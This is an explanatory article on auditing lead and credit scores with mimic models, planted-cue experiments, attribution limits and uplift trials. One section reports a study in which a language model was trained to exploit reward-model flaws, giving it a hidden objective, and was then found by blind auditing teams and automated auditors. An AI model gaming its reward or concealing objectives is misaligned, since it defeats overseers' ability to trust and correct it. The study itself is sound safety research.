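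A flat curve for race shows only that the score does not vary with race among people who are alike on the other features. Average scores can still differ between racial groups if one of those features is a proxy for race. Neither test involved a rule that the score's builders didn't know about.

### Lending Club and COMPAS

The audit closest to customer scoring concerns Lending Club, an online lender that published its ratings and the results of its loans. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011, all of which had run their full term. They did not know what kind of model the lender used or which features the model took as input.

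According to the outcome model, having a mortgage increased the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans. The effect reached 0.2 in log-odds, enough to raise a 10 per cent risk to about 12 per cent. The effect was much smaller in the mimic. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously and with a delay.

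The outcome model learned from defaults that had not yet happened when the lender rated the loans, which may explain part of the gap. The labels are also selective, since the data cover only loans that Lending Club financed.

They also audited COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The effect of previous offences was very similar in the mimic and the outcome model. But COMPAS gave African Americans and women higher scores than the outcomes supported, and gave 18- and 19-year-olds lower ones. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences, including too few cases (only 3 per cent of the people were aged 18 to 20) and a black box that is simpler than the outcome model. Subtracting one model's effects from the other's does not show which of these reasons explains a difference.

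The curves are more trustworthy when the mimic has higher fidelity, meaning closer agreement with the black box. On Lending Club's scale of 2 to 36, the additive mimic with pairs had a typical error of 2.52, compared with 3.27 for a linear model and 2.48 for a random forest. The curves therefore captured nearly everything the forest could learn from the same features. On the ten-point COMPAS scale, every mimic, including the forest, was off by about 2 points. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the problem was probably not a shortage of cases.

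### Testing for missing features

A more likely reason is that COMPAS uses information that was not in the table. Missing information can make an audit misleading as well as incomplete. In the trade fair example, a vendor's score might depend only on demonstration requests, while the table records only trade fair attendance. Most leads had done both or neither, so the mimic would match the score fairly well and show attendance as a criterion, although the score never used it.

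Tan and colleagues propose a test that compares the errors of the two models. Suppose a vendor's score uses news about investment in a company, and companies with fresh money buy more often. If the table lacks this information, the mimic will underestimate these companies' scores and the outcome model will underestimate their chance of buying. The two models will then tend to make large errors on the same leads. The auditor therefore calculates the correlation between

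|Ŝ − *S*| and |Ô − *O*|

where *O* is the real outcome and Ô the outcome model's prediction. For COMPAS, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that an important feature was missing. For Lending Club, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

The test detects a missing feature only if the score uses it and it helps predict the outcome. A vendor's score might use a feature that has nothing to do with buying. Leaving that feature out would reduce the mimic's fidelity without making the outcome model worse, so the two models' errors would not be correlated. An auditor who finds low fidelity should therefore suspect a missing feature even when the test finds nothing.

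### Auditing a sales score

To use the method in sales, a company exports its closed leads with the score each one had when it arrived. Many databases keep only the latest score, which may already reflect later conversations. The feature values must also date from the day of the score. Otherwise, fields filled in later, such as the billing address, will get a large weight in the outcome model but not in the mimic, creating a false difference between the two models.

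With invented numbers, the result of such an audit might look like this, in log-odds:

| | Mimic model | Outcome model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited the price page | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Northern region | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Mid-size retailer | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |

In the second row, the score gives northern leads 0.8 more than this company's sales justify, enough to raise a 10 per cent chance to 20 per cent. A vendor's model trained on other companies' customers could produce such a gap.

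The third row shows a problem the audit misses. In the earlier example, mid-size retailers bought more often because sellers called more of them. Their recorded conversion was 16.4 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for other leads, a gap of 1.6 in log-odds. A score trained on such records learns that gap, and so does the outcome model, so the difference between the two is zero. The audit would suggest that the score treats retailers correctly, even though a call raises the chance of buying by the same amount in both groups.

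This is an inference from how the method works, since Tan and colleagues did not audit a sales score. They do make the related point that the outcomes recorded for COMPAS may themselves reflect discrimination against African Americans. Subtraction compares a score with the records, so it can reveal where the two differ but not where the records are a poor guide.

The blind spot would remain after the company started following the score. The gap in the records would widen, as in the earlier example, but calibrating the score to those records would widen the score's gap to match, so the difference would again be zero.

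The auditor can still look at the mimic's curves on their own and ask why being a retailer adds 1.6 to the score. If the company has a call log, the auditor can also train the outcome model only on leads that sellers called. In the example, this reduces the outcome model's value for retailers to zero, which reveals the full difference of 1.6 between the two models. With real data, the earlier caution about sellers calling the keenest leads still applies.

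### Mimics of a ranking

Tan and colleagues measured fidelity on the score, but a sales team acts on the order. The two can disagree, as in this invented list of five leads:

| | Black box | Mimic A | Mimic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Lead 2 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| Lead 3 | 49 | 49 | 30 |
| Lead 4 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Lead 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | 6.4 | 20.7 |
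| Kendall's τ | | 0.4 | 1 |

Mimic A has a much smaller error than Mimic B, but it reverses the order of leads 2, 3 and 4. If the team had time for only two calls and used Mimic A's ranking, it would call leads 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. Mimic B ranks every lead correctly, even though all but one of its scores are wrong.

*Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data* (Singh and Anand, 2016) tested how well a mimic can reproduce a black box's ranking. Singh and Anand trained two black boxes to rank web pages, one on pairs of pages and one on whole lists, and had each rank the pages for new queries. They then converted the ranks into grades, giving the top five pages the highest grade and the next five the second highest. They trained tree-based mimics on these grades, once with all the features and once with 24 that they considered easy to understand,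 such as whether a page contains the words of the query.

With 15,000 queries for training, the agreement with the black box, measured by Kendall's τ, was:

| Black box trained on | Features of the mimic | Whole list | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | All | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Pairs | 24 readable ones | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Whole lists | All | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Whole lists | 24 readable ones | 0.44 | 0.15 |

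If there are no ties, a τ of 0.44 means that 72 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.15 means about 58 per cent. The readable mimic of the list-trained ranker therefore reproduced the general order but was a poor guide to the top ten. The top of the ranking matters most for a call list, so an auditor should measure fidelity there separately.

More training data did not always help. For the black box trained on pairs, the mimic with all the features reached a τ of 0.87 with 100 training queries and did worse with more. Singh and Anand take this as a sign that auditors need to choose the training examples carefully.

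The results also show that a readable mimic can perform as well as the black box without describing it. For both the black box trained on pairs and its mimic, about 56 per cent of the top ten pages were relevant, but their orders within the top ten had little in common. Equal performance is therefore not enough for a vendor to show that a simple model explains its score.

An additive model can also be the ranker itself. The pairwise loss described earlier uses only the difference between two scores, and in an additive model that difference splits up feature by feature:

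s_i − s_j = [h₁(x₁ of lead *i*) − h₁(x₁ of lead *j*)] + [h₂(x₂ of lead *i*) − h₂(x₂ of lead *j*)] + …

When two leads' scores are compared, the base cancels out, and so does any feature that is the same for both. In the example of 400 leads, a small company that visited the price page scores 0.98 higher than a large one that did not. Size accounts for 0.86 of this difference and the visit for 0.12. The pair adds 0.84 to both scores, so it doesn't affect their order. No separate method is needed to explain why one lead ranks above another.

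### Whether to use a readable model from the start

If people can read an additive model directly, a company might not need a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case for high-stakes decisions in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. She also thinks complex models are seldom much more accurate than simple ones when the data has meaningful columns. When many different models fit equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, also argues that simple, accurate models exist for many real datasets.

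*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example. Researchers had trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could go home. One model learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

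The researchers decided not to use a neural network, although it was more accurate, because it might have contained similar rules that nobody could see. In the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, asthma was a separate term that a doctor could find and correct. The builders have to change the term itself, because if they delete the feature and retrain, proxies for it may reproduce its effect.

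Like the retailer rule, the asthma rule arose because people treated one group differently. Subtracting an outcome model would have missed the asthma rule too, since both models would have learned it. Doctors noticed it because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Sales managers who believe that retailers are their best leads would be reassured by a high value for retailers. A readable model therefore helps most when a rule contradicts something the reader knows independently.

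Defenders of complex models reply that accuracy sometimes requires them. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says that complex models are not always better, but can be when the real relationship is complicated and there is enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that neural networks are generally the best choice when data are plentiful, and that additive models are competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

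Additive models are harder to use on text, because they need their input as separate features. The language model at Li Auto scores the written records of sales conversations directly. To use an additive model, someone would first have to turn those records into features such as "mentioned a competitor", and would lose whatever the features left out. If another language model filled in the features, people could see how they add up to the final score, but not how each one got its value.

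Some evidence lies between the two positions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which a readable model was only slightly less accurate than combinations of many models. It also cites research on public policy that found no direct trade-off and no evidence that readable models were inherently easier to explain.

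### How much accuracy a readable model costs

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets of tabular data and rated them with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven. The EBM, the more readable of the two models compared here, had 1,292 points, and LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, had 1,532, which implies that LightGBM would do better on about four datasets in five.

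A rating counts wins, however narrow they are. On four of the datasets that resemble customer scoring, most of the differences in AUC were small:

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Response to a marketing campaign | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.919 |
| Credit default | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
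| "Is this a good customer" | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.748 |

These figures are for tuned models that combine several settings, but an EBM with default settings came within 0.003 of them each time. For the bank, the EBM puts one more pair of customers in every hundred in the wrong order than the best model does, and a linear model would put nine more in the wrong order than the EBM. All of these tests split the data at random, so they do not show how well the models work when customers change over time.

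The best black boxes have since improved. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets. The EBM has 1,254 points, LightGBM 1,411 and the leader 1,957. The leader is a foundation model, which learns from many other tables in advance and then takes a company's past cases as examples, without further training. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 21 per cent lower than the EBM's, up from 14 per cent in the 2025 comparison. The gap also widened for LightGBM, which uses boosted trees, from 8 to 17 per cent.

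Other comparisons are more favourable to additive models. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. However, it uses every possible pair of features, so with 30 features a reader would have 435 heat maps to read.

They also tested how models perform on cases unlike those in training, by holding out a region of the data for testing. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The median advantage was 0.12 in R², the share of variation that a model explains. This could matter to a company entering a new market, but the researchers chose the datasets from a larger group by their own criteria, and all of them involved predicting a quantity from numerical features.

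*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 datasets and finds that neither type of model consistently performs better. Neural networks tended to do better with more cases and more features. Most of these networks were small, so the review offers little evidence about foundation models.

The choice among readable models also depends on the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a lead buys, so a company would have to try several.

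A company that has carried out a Distill-and-Compare audit already has a possible replacement for its score in the outcome model, which is readable and predicts who will buy. It can compare the AUCs of that model and its current score on leads that closed after both were trained. If the two are close, the company loses little accuracy by switching, and the sales team gets a score whose criteria it can see. The new score would still rank mid-size retailers too high if the company trained it on the records in the example.

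## Experiments with known answers: whether explanations reveal a rule nobody suspects

Inspection methods and mimic models show what a score depends on, but not how often someone using them would notice a bad rule. Researchers can't work out that rate from the rules auditors have found in real models, because nobody knows how many the auditors missed. They therefore put a false cue into the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and test whether a method or a person finds it without a hint.

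A company could run the same test on its own sales records. Suppose an analyst edits the region codes so that most won deals are coded "North" and most lost deals have other codes. She trains ten models on the edited records and ten on the originals, then gives all twenty to a colleague. If he reports a problem with region in six of the models trained on edited records and three of the others, his detection rate is 60 per cent and his false alarm rate is 30 per cent. Both rates matter because someone who reported a problem with region in every model would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

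The result also depends on what the auditor knows beforehand. Checking whether a model uses region is much easier than working out which of its 40 inputs, if any, it uses wrongly.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds from images. They used a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

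They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only on images from one class, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model had learned a cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cued class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They counted a model as clean only if fewer than 10 per cent switched, for every cue and class.

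The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps, of which they tried four versions, mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a concept, such as a particular bone, that the auditor names and supplies examples of. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected an answer.

To judge the heat maps, they measured how similar two maps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. For bone age, the four versions gave these ranges:

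| Heat maps compared | Hospital tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Cued model on cued images, against a map that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Clean model against cued model, both on cued images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Clean model against cued model, both on ordinary images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The first row shows that the heat maps mark the tag fairly well when an auditor already suspects it and looks at images that contain it. They mostly miss the blur. The second row suggests a risk of false alarms, because the maps for a clean model partly resemble those for a model that uses the tag.

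The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the cue and looks at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps don't reliably reveal the cue in that case. Three of the four versions scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the maps from clean and cued models did look different. That difference is hard to interpret because two clean models might differ just as much. An auditor with a single model also has no clean version to compare it with.

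Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the auditor tested for them by name. When the auditor tested only medical concepts, the clean and cued models looked alike. Influence rankings could point to a cue only if the auditor happened to ask about an image that contained it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge the dog-breed models. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one kind of explanation or only the model's predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

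| | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Cued model, no warning | Cued model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores opposed using the cued model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people more hesitant about it, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. Influence rankings made people equally hesitant about the clean model. A company that deploys a model unless someone objects would probably have deployed the cued one.

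These ratings aren't quite a detection rate, because a person can dislike a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

### Information that people cannot see

In a partial reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In one of their checks, heat maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, where a perfect explanation scores 1.

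They replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which of the remaining 60 relied on the cue. Guessing would be right half the time.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. On one set of images, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 per cent with influence rankings. On the other set, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time with heat maps, but 68 to 87 per cent with influence rankings. With concept scores, it was right 57 to 74 per cent of the time across both sets.

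Heat maps from the second set contained evidence of the cue, even for images that lacked it and belonged to another class. People could see nothing unusual in those maps, so a human auditor would miss the evidence.

However, the cue was "unknown" only in a limited sense. The classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly that cue and 70 without it, whereas a company auditing its lead score has only one model. The two papers are compatible, because an explanation can contain enough information to expose a cue and a person who isn't looking for that cue can still miss it.

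### An impossibility result, and tests on tables

Customer scores are mostly computed from tabular data, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists shortcuts outside image classification as an open research challenge. The mimic models described earlier did recover known rules from tabular data, but only when the auditors had the right features.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a basic question that an auditor might ask of a table: if this feature changed a little, what would happen to this score? They proved that attributions such as SHAP can be no better than guessing at answering it, under four conditions:

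- The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score of the background data. If the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's attribution also depends only on its own curve.
- The feature can take more than a few values.
- Some of the background data lie outside the range of values that the auditor is asking about.
- The model is flexible enough to behave in either of the ways the auditor wants to tell apart, and to behave differently elsewhere.

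SHAP meets the first condition, and ordinary neural networks meet the last. Linear models are not flexible enough, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. When all four conditions hold, an auditor who sees only the attribution faces this limit:

detection rate in the worst case ≤ false alarm rate in the worst case

Tossing a coin does equally well. The reason is that an attribution compares a case with background cases that may be far away. Suppose three models score companies by size alone, the lead has 100 staff, and half the background companies have 10 staff and half have 1,000:

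| Staff | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 90 | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| 100 (the lead) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 110 | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Attribution to size | 0 | 0 | +15 points |

Size has an attribution of zero in both Model A and Model B, although it is the only input they use. Ten more staff would raise the lead's score in Model A and lower it in Model B. Models A and C treat companies of about this size identically, yet their attributions differ by 15 points.

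The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may do better on the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one family of simple curves, attributions have the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables, including one about credit approval. They checked whether attributions showed which way a score would move and whether the score was sensitive to a feature.

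SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the slope of the score sometimes did much better, but nobody could have predicted on which tables. The proof and the experiments cover neural networks, whereas many sales scores come from boosted trees. Trees can also produce the three models in the example, so there is no obvious reason to expect attributions to be safer to rely on for trees.

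The alternative is to ask the model directly by changing the feature and scoring the case again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent of its range can move a score by more than 1 percentage point, and the score never changes faster than the feature. With *n* randomly chosen changes, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 0.4)^*n*

Five changes are enough for a detection rate of 92 per cent. The number of scores needed rises steeply when the auditor has to vary several features together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 scores. As in the experiments with images, searching for an unsuspected combination takes much more work than confirming one suspicion. The guarantee also assumes that scores change gradually, but scores from boosted trees move in steps,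 and a few random changes could miss a narrow step.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related limit for much simpler functions. One group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail, though attributions to whole groups can succeed. This is another reason to treat overlapping inputs to a sales score, such as demonstration requests and trade fair visits, as one group.

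### When methods disagree

Auditors often try several explanation methods, hoping the results will agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

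Most interviewees compared explanations by their most important features, the order of those features and whether each one raised or lowered the score. The researchers turned these comparisons into measures. Suppose LIME's top three features for a lead are, in order, company size, price-page visits and region, and SHAP's are price-page visits, company size and lead source. Feature agreement is 0.67 because the lists share two of three features. Rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists.

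They applied six explanation methods to models trained on two tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and one of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan applicants, possibly because there were more features to rank. They disagreed about as much on boosted trees as on random forests.

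Some of the agreement is also guaranteed, because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. Feature agreement for the defendants therefore could not fall below 0.6.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they had to choose, many picked KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, but that is weak evidence that its explanations are right.

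Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Methods that share a weakness, such as relying on implausible background cases, can agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how builders can control the amount of disagreement during training. If they train a model so that its explanations agree, the agreement is no longer an independent check. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so a buyer needs evidence beyond the vendor's explanations.

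*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, proves a theorem about overlapping features which implies that better software would not remove all of the instability either. A computer program has checked the proof. The preprint extends the argument to fairness audits, where a company that retrains its scoring model may get a different answer about which feature causes a gap between groups.

### How people read explanations

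Even a correct explanation helps only if its reader understands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues tested this by putting common faults into tabular data about people's incomes, such as replacing missing ages with the average age. They then watched data scientists explore a model with SHAP or the curves of an additive model, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could describe accurately what the plots showed. Krishna and colleagues summarise the result as data scientists failing to use such tools effectively to find faults in models.

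The experiment closely resembles customer scoring. Filling in missing ages with the average can create a spike in the curve at that age. A reader who assumes the spike describes people rather than record-keeping may invent a reason why customers of that age behave differently.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a linear model. Only some participants could see the model's weights. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's estimates but made them less likely to notice when the model was badly wrong about an unusual flat. The extra numbers may have drawn their attention away from the flat.

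A sales team shown a list of reasons beside each score could face the same problem. Salespeople might learn what raises a score and still be worse at spotting wrong scores than they would be without the reasons. To find out, a company would have to include some deliberately wrong scores in a test and compare salespeople who see the reasons with those who don't.

### A blind audit of a language model

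A larger experiment shows that people can find an unsuspected rule with enough time and access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) started with a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train such models using a reward model, a second model that grades their answers. The researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model to exploit many of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that were in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general rule to give whatever answers reward models overrate.

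Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing what the researchers had planted:

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internal weights and its training data | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model and examined its internal workings. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered more. The sample is also small, with one model and four teams, and people who take part in such an exercise know that there is probably something to find.

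Anthropic later gave the same task to an automated auditor, a language model with similar tools. The company's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single run found the cause 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42 per cent. The repeated runs give a better idea of reliability than the four human teams do, but only for one planted objective.

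The audit limits how far the result of Adebayo and colleagues applies, because their participants did not have the training data to search. A company that trains its own lead score can search its sales records for fields with odd codes or impossible dates. A company that buys scores from a vendor is closer to the fourth team's position.

### Cues that nobody planted

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examines cues that occur naturally. The study tried to predict whether 33,158 claims would succeed at the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The models read short descriptions of the claims and summaries of the facts, but a language model had produced both from judgments the tribunal wrote after deciding each case. The instructions for the summaries were designed to keep the result out, but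 at least one of two experts still found language that revealed it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

The researchers examined a simple model based on 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model sorted the phrases by whether they revealed the outcome, without seeing how much weight the prediction model gave them. It flagged 200, or 4 per cent, including "respondents failed to". The researchers then removed these phrases at different stages and measured macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three possible outcomes (win, loss and other) and has a maximum of 100:

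| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All 5,000 | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |

Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 when given the same descriptions and summaries, so the 200 phrases alone were enough to beat them. But removing the phrases and retraining lowered the model's score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still learn genuine legal patterns without the obvious shortcuts.

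Another explanation is that the retrained model used shortcuts nobody had flagged among the remaining 4,800 phrases, much as other fields replaced the total bill in the phone company data. The small drop after retraining fits either explanation. Predictions from documents written before the decision could show which is right, but researchers can rarely obtain such documents.

The sorting was also uncertain. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 22 (73 per cent). The language model agreed with the PhD candidate on 67 per cent and with the professor on only 53 per cent, barely more than expected from a coin toss. One flagged phrase with a strong weight was "unauthorised deduction from", which may be part of the name of a common claim about wages. A worker would know the type of claim before the hearing, so some of the 56.07 may come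 from legitimate information.

A company could audit sellers' notes in the same way, by having reviewers flag phrases such as "sent the contract", then masking those phrases and retraining the model. Comparing the retrained model with the original would show how much the original depends on the flagged phrases. It wouldn't give a detection rate, because the company wouldn't know which phrases the reviewers had missed.

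### What planted rules cannot show

Planting a rule lets auditors check a method against a known answer, but planted rules may be easier to find than natural ones. In the X-ray experiment, adding a cue changed the answer for more than 85 per cent of the images tested. A natural rule in a lead score might move a few hundred leads by several places each and never decide a case alone. A method that reliably finds a cue as strong as the one in the X-rays could still miss such a rule.

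Each cued model in that experiment also had one deliberate cue, while a real score may contain dozens of questionable rules that overlap. The retailer rule, for instance, could be spread across industry codes, the number of shop addresses and phrases in sellers' notes. Each of these inputs would have a small effect, so an auditor who removed one might see no change.

Adebayo and colleagues ruled out their three planted cues in the clean models, but those models could have picked up something else from the original images. If an auditor correctly reported it, the experiment would count the report as a false alarm.

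Some natural rules may be easier to find than planted ones because a knowledgeable reader recognises them as absurd, as with the asthma and jewellery rules. Such knowledge is less useful for spotting a planted hospital tag. The detection rate for a planted cue therefore can't simply be adjusted up or down to estimate the rate for natural rules.

A company can reduce the gap by planting rules that resemble the ones it fears. The analyst could raise the win rate of northern deals by 20, 10 and 5 percentage points in separate copies of the records, or spread the effect over several related fields, instead of making "North" an almost perfect sign of a sale. The results would show how strong a rule has to be before her colleagues notice it, but only for the kinds of rule she thought to plant.

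## Field trials: whether scores and their explanations improve sales

A field trial measures what happens when a company acts on a score. Sales may rise because the score picks leads whom a call would persuade, or because the reasons shown beside the score help salespeople. A company can get either benefit without the other, so each needs its own trial.

### What a call changes

Uplift is the change in a customer's chance of buying that contact causes:

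uplift = P(buys if contacted) − P(buys if not contacted)

Someone who will almost certainly buy anyway has a high score and an uplift near zero. If a call would put someone off, the uplift is negative. In the earlier retailer example, the uplift was 18 points for both retailers and other leads, although retailers scored much higher.

Nobody can observe the uplift of a single lead, because a company either calls that lead or doesn't. But if the company chooses at random whom to call, the called and uncalled leads will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The difference between their buying rates then estimates the average uplift.

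An uplift model estimates this difference for each kind of customer. *Affordable Uplift* (Haupt, Jacob and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to build one. The simpler way is to train one model on contacted customers and another on the rest, then subtract the second prediction from the first. The other, a causal forest, averages many trees that split customers where the effect of contact differs most.

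An uplift model can have unstated rules too. Contacting customers at random keeps the sellers' habits out of its training data, but a region code can still act as a proxy, and the model can learn a rule by chance from a small sample.

### Ascarza's two experiments

The best-known trials concern keeping customers. Companies often predict which customers are likely to leave, or "churn", and send an offer to those at highest risk. "Retention Futility", a 2018 article by the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza, tested this practice with two field experiments.

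Ascarza used data from two field trials. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letter for a random group of members. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Ascarza modelled how strongly different customers responded, then compared targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their sensitivity to the offer.

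According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, targeting customers by their sensitivity to a retention offer reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting them by their risk of leaving. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

Neither company ran the two targeting policies side by side. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, describes the comparison as simulations on data from both experiments. This works because chance decided who received the offer, so any group of customers contains some who got it and some who didn't. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

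| Customers the rule would target | Left after an offer | Left without an offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of leaving | 42% | 40% | +2 points |
| Highest sensitivity to the offer | 15% | 21% | −6 points |

The people in the first row are more likely to leave, but the offer doesn't make them more likely to stay. A company that judged its score only by how well it predicted churn would be satisfied with the first rule.

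The analyst has to measure these effects on test data. Otherwise, chance differences will look like sensitivity and make the second rule seem better than it is.

### Later trials

*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) gives an example of how contacting customers can do harm. A mobile phone company was losing 9 per cent of its customers a year. Churn rose to 10 per cent when the company sent everyone a retention offer, but fell to 7.8 per cent when it used an uplift model to choose 30 per cent of customers to receive the offer.

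If other conditions stayed the same, the targeted offer saved 12 customers in every 1,000, while the offer to everyone lost 10. Contacting the 700 left out of the targeted offer must then have lost 22 of them, about 3 per cent. But the figures seem to come from successive campaigns, so other changes in the market could explain part of the difference.

*Segment Discovery* (2024) and *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describe what appears to be a single trial at a service provider. The company had been sending messages to customers whose predicted chance of staying was below 0.391. In a randomised experiment, customers with scores above 0.6 hardly responded to the messages, and those with very low scores responded negatively. A policy that contacted only the 6.5 per cent of customers with the highest estimated uplift gave these results:

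| Policy compared with the new one | Advantage of the new policy in retention (relative) |
|---|---|
| Old score rule | 2.35% |
| Contact everyone | 2.79% |
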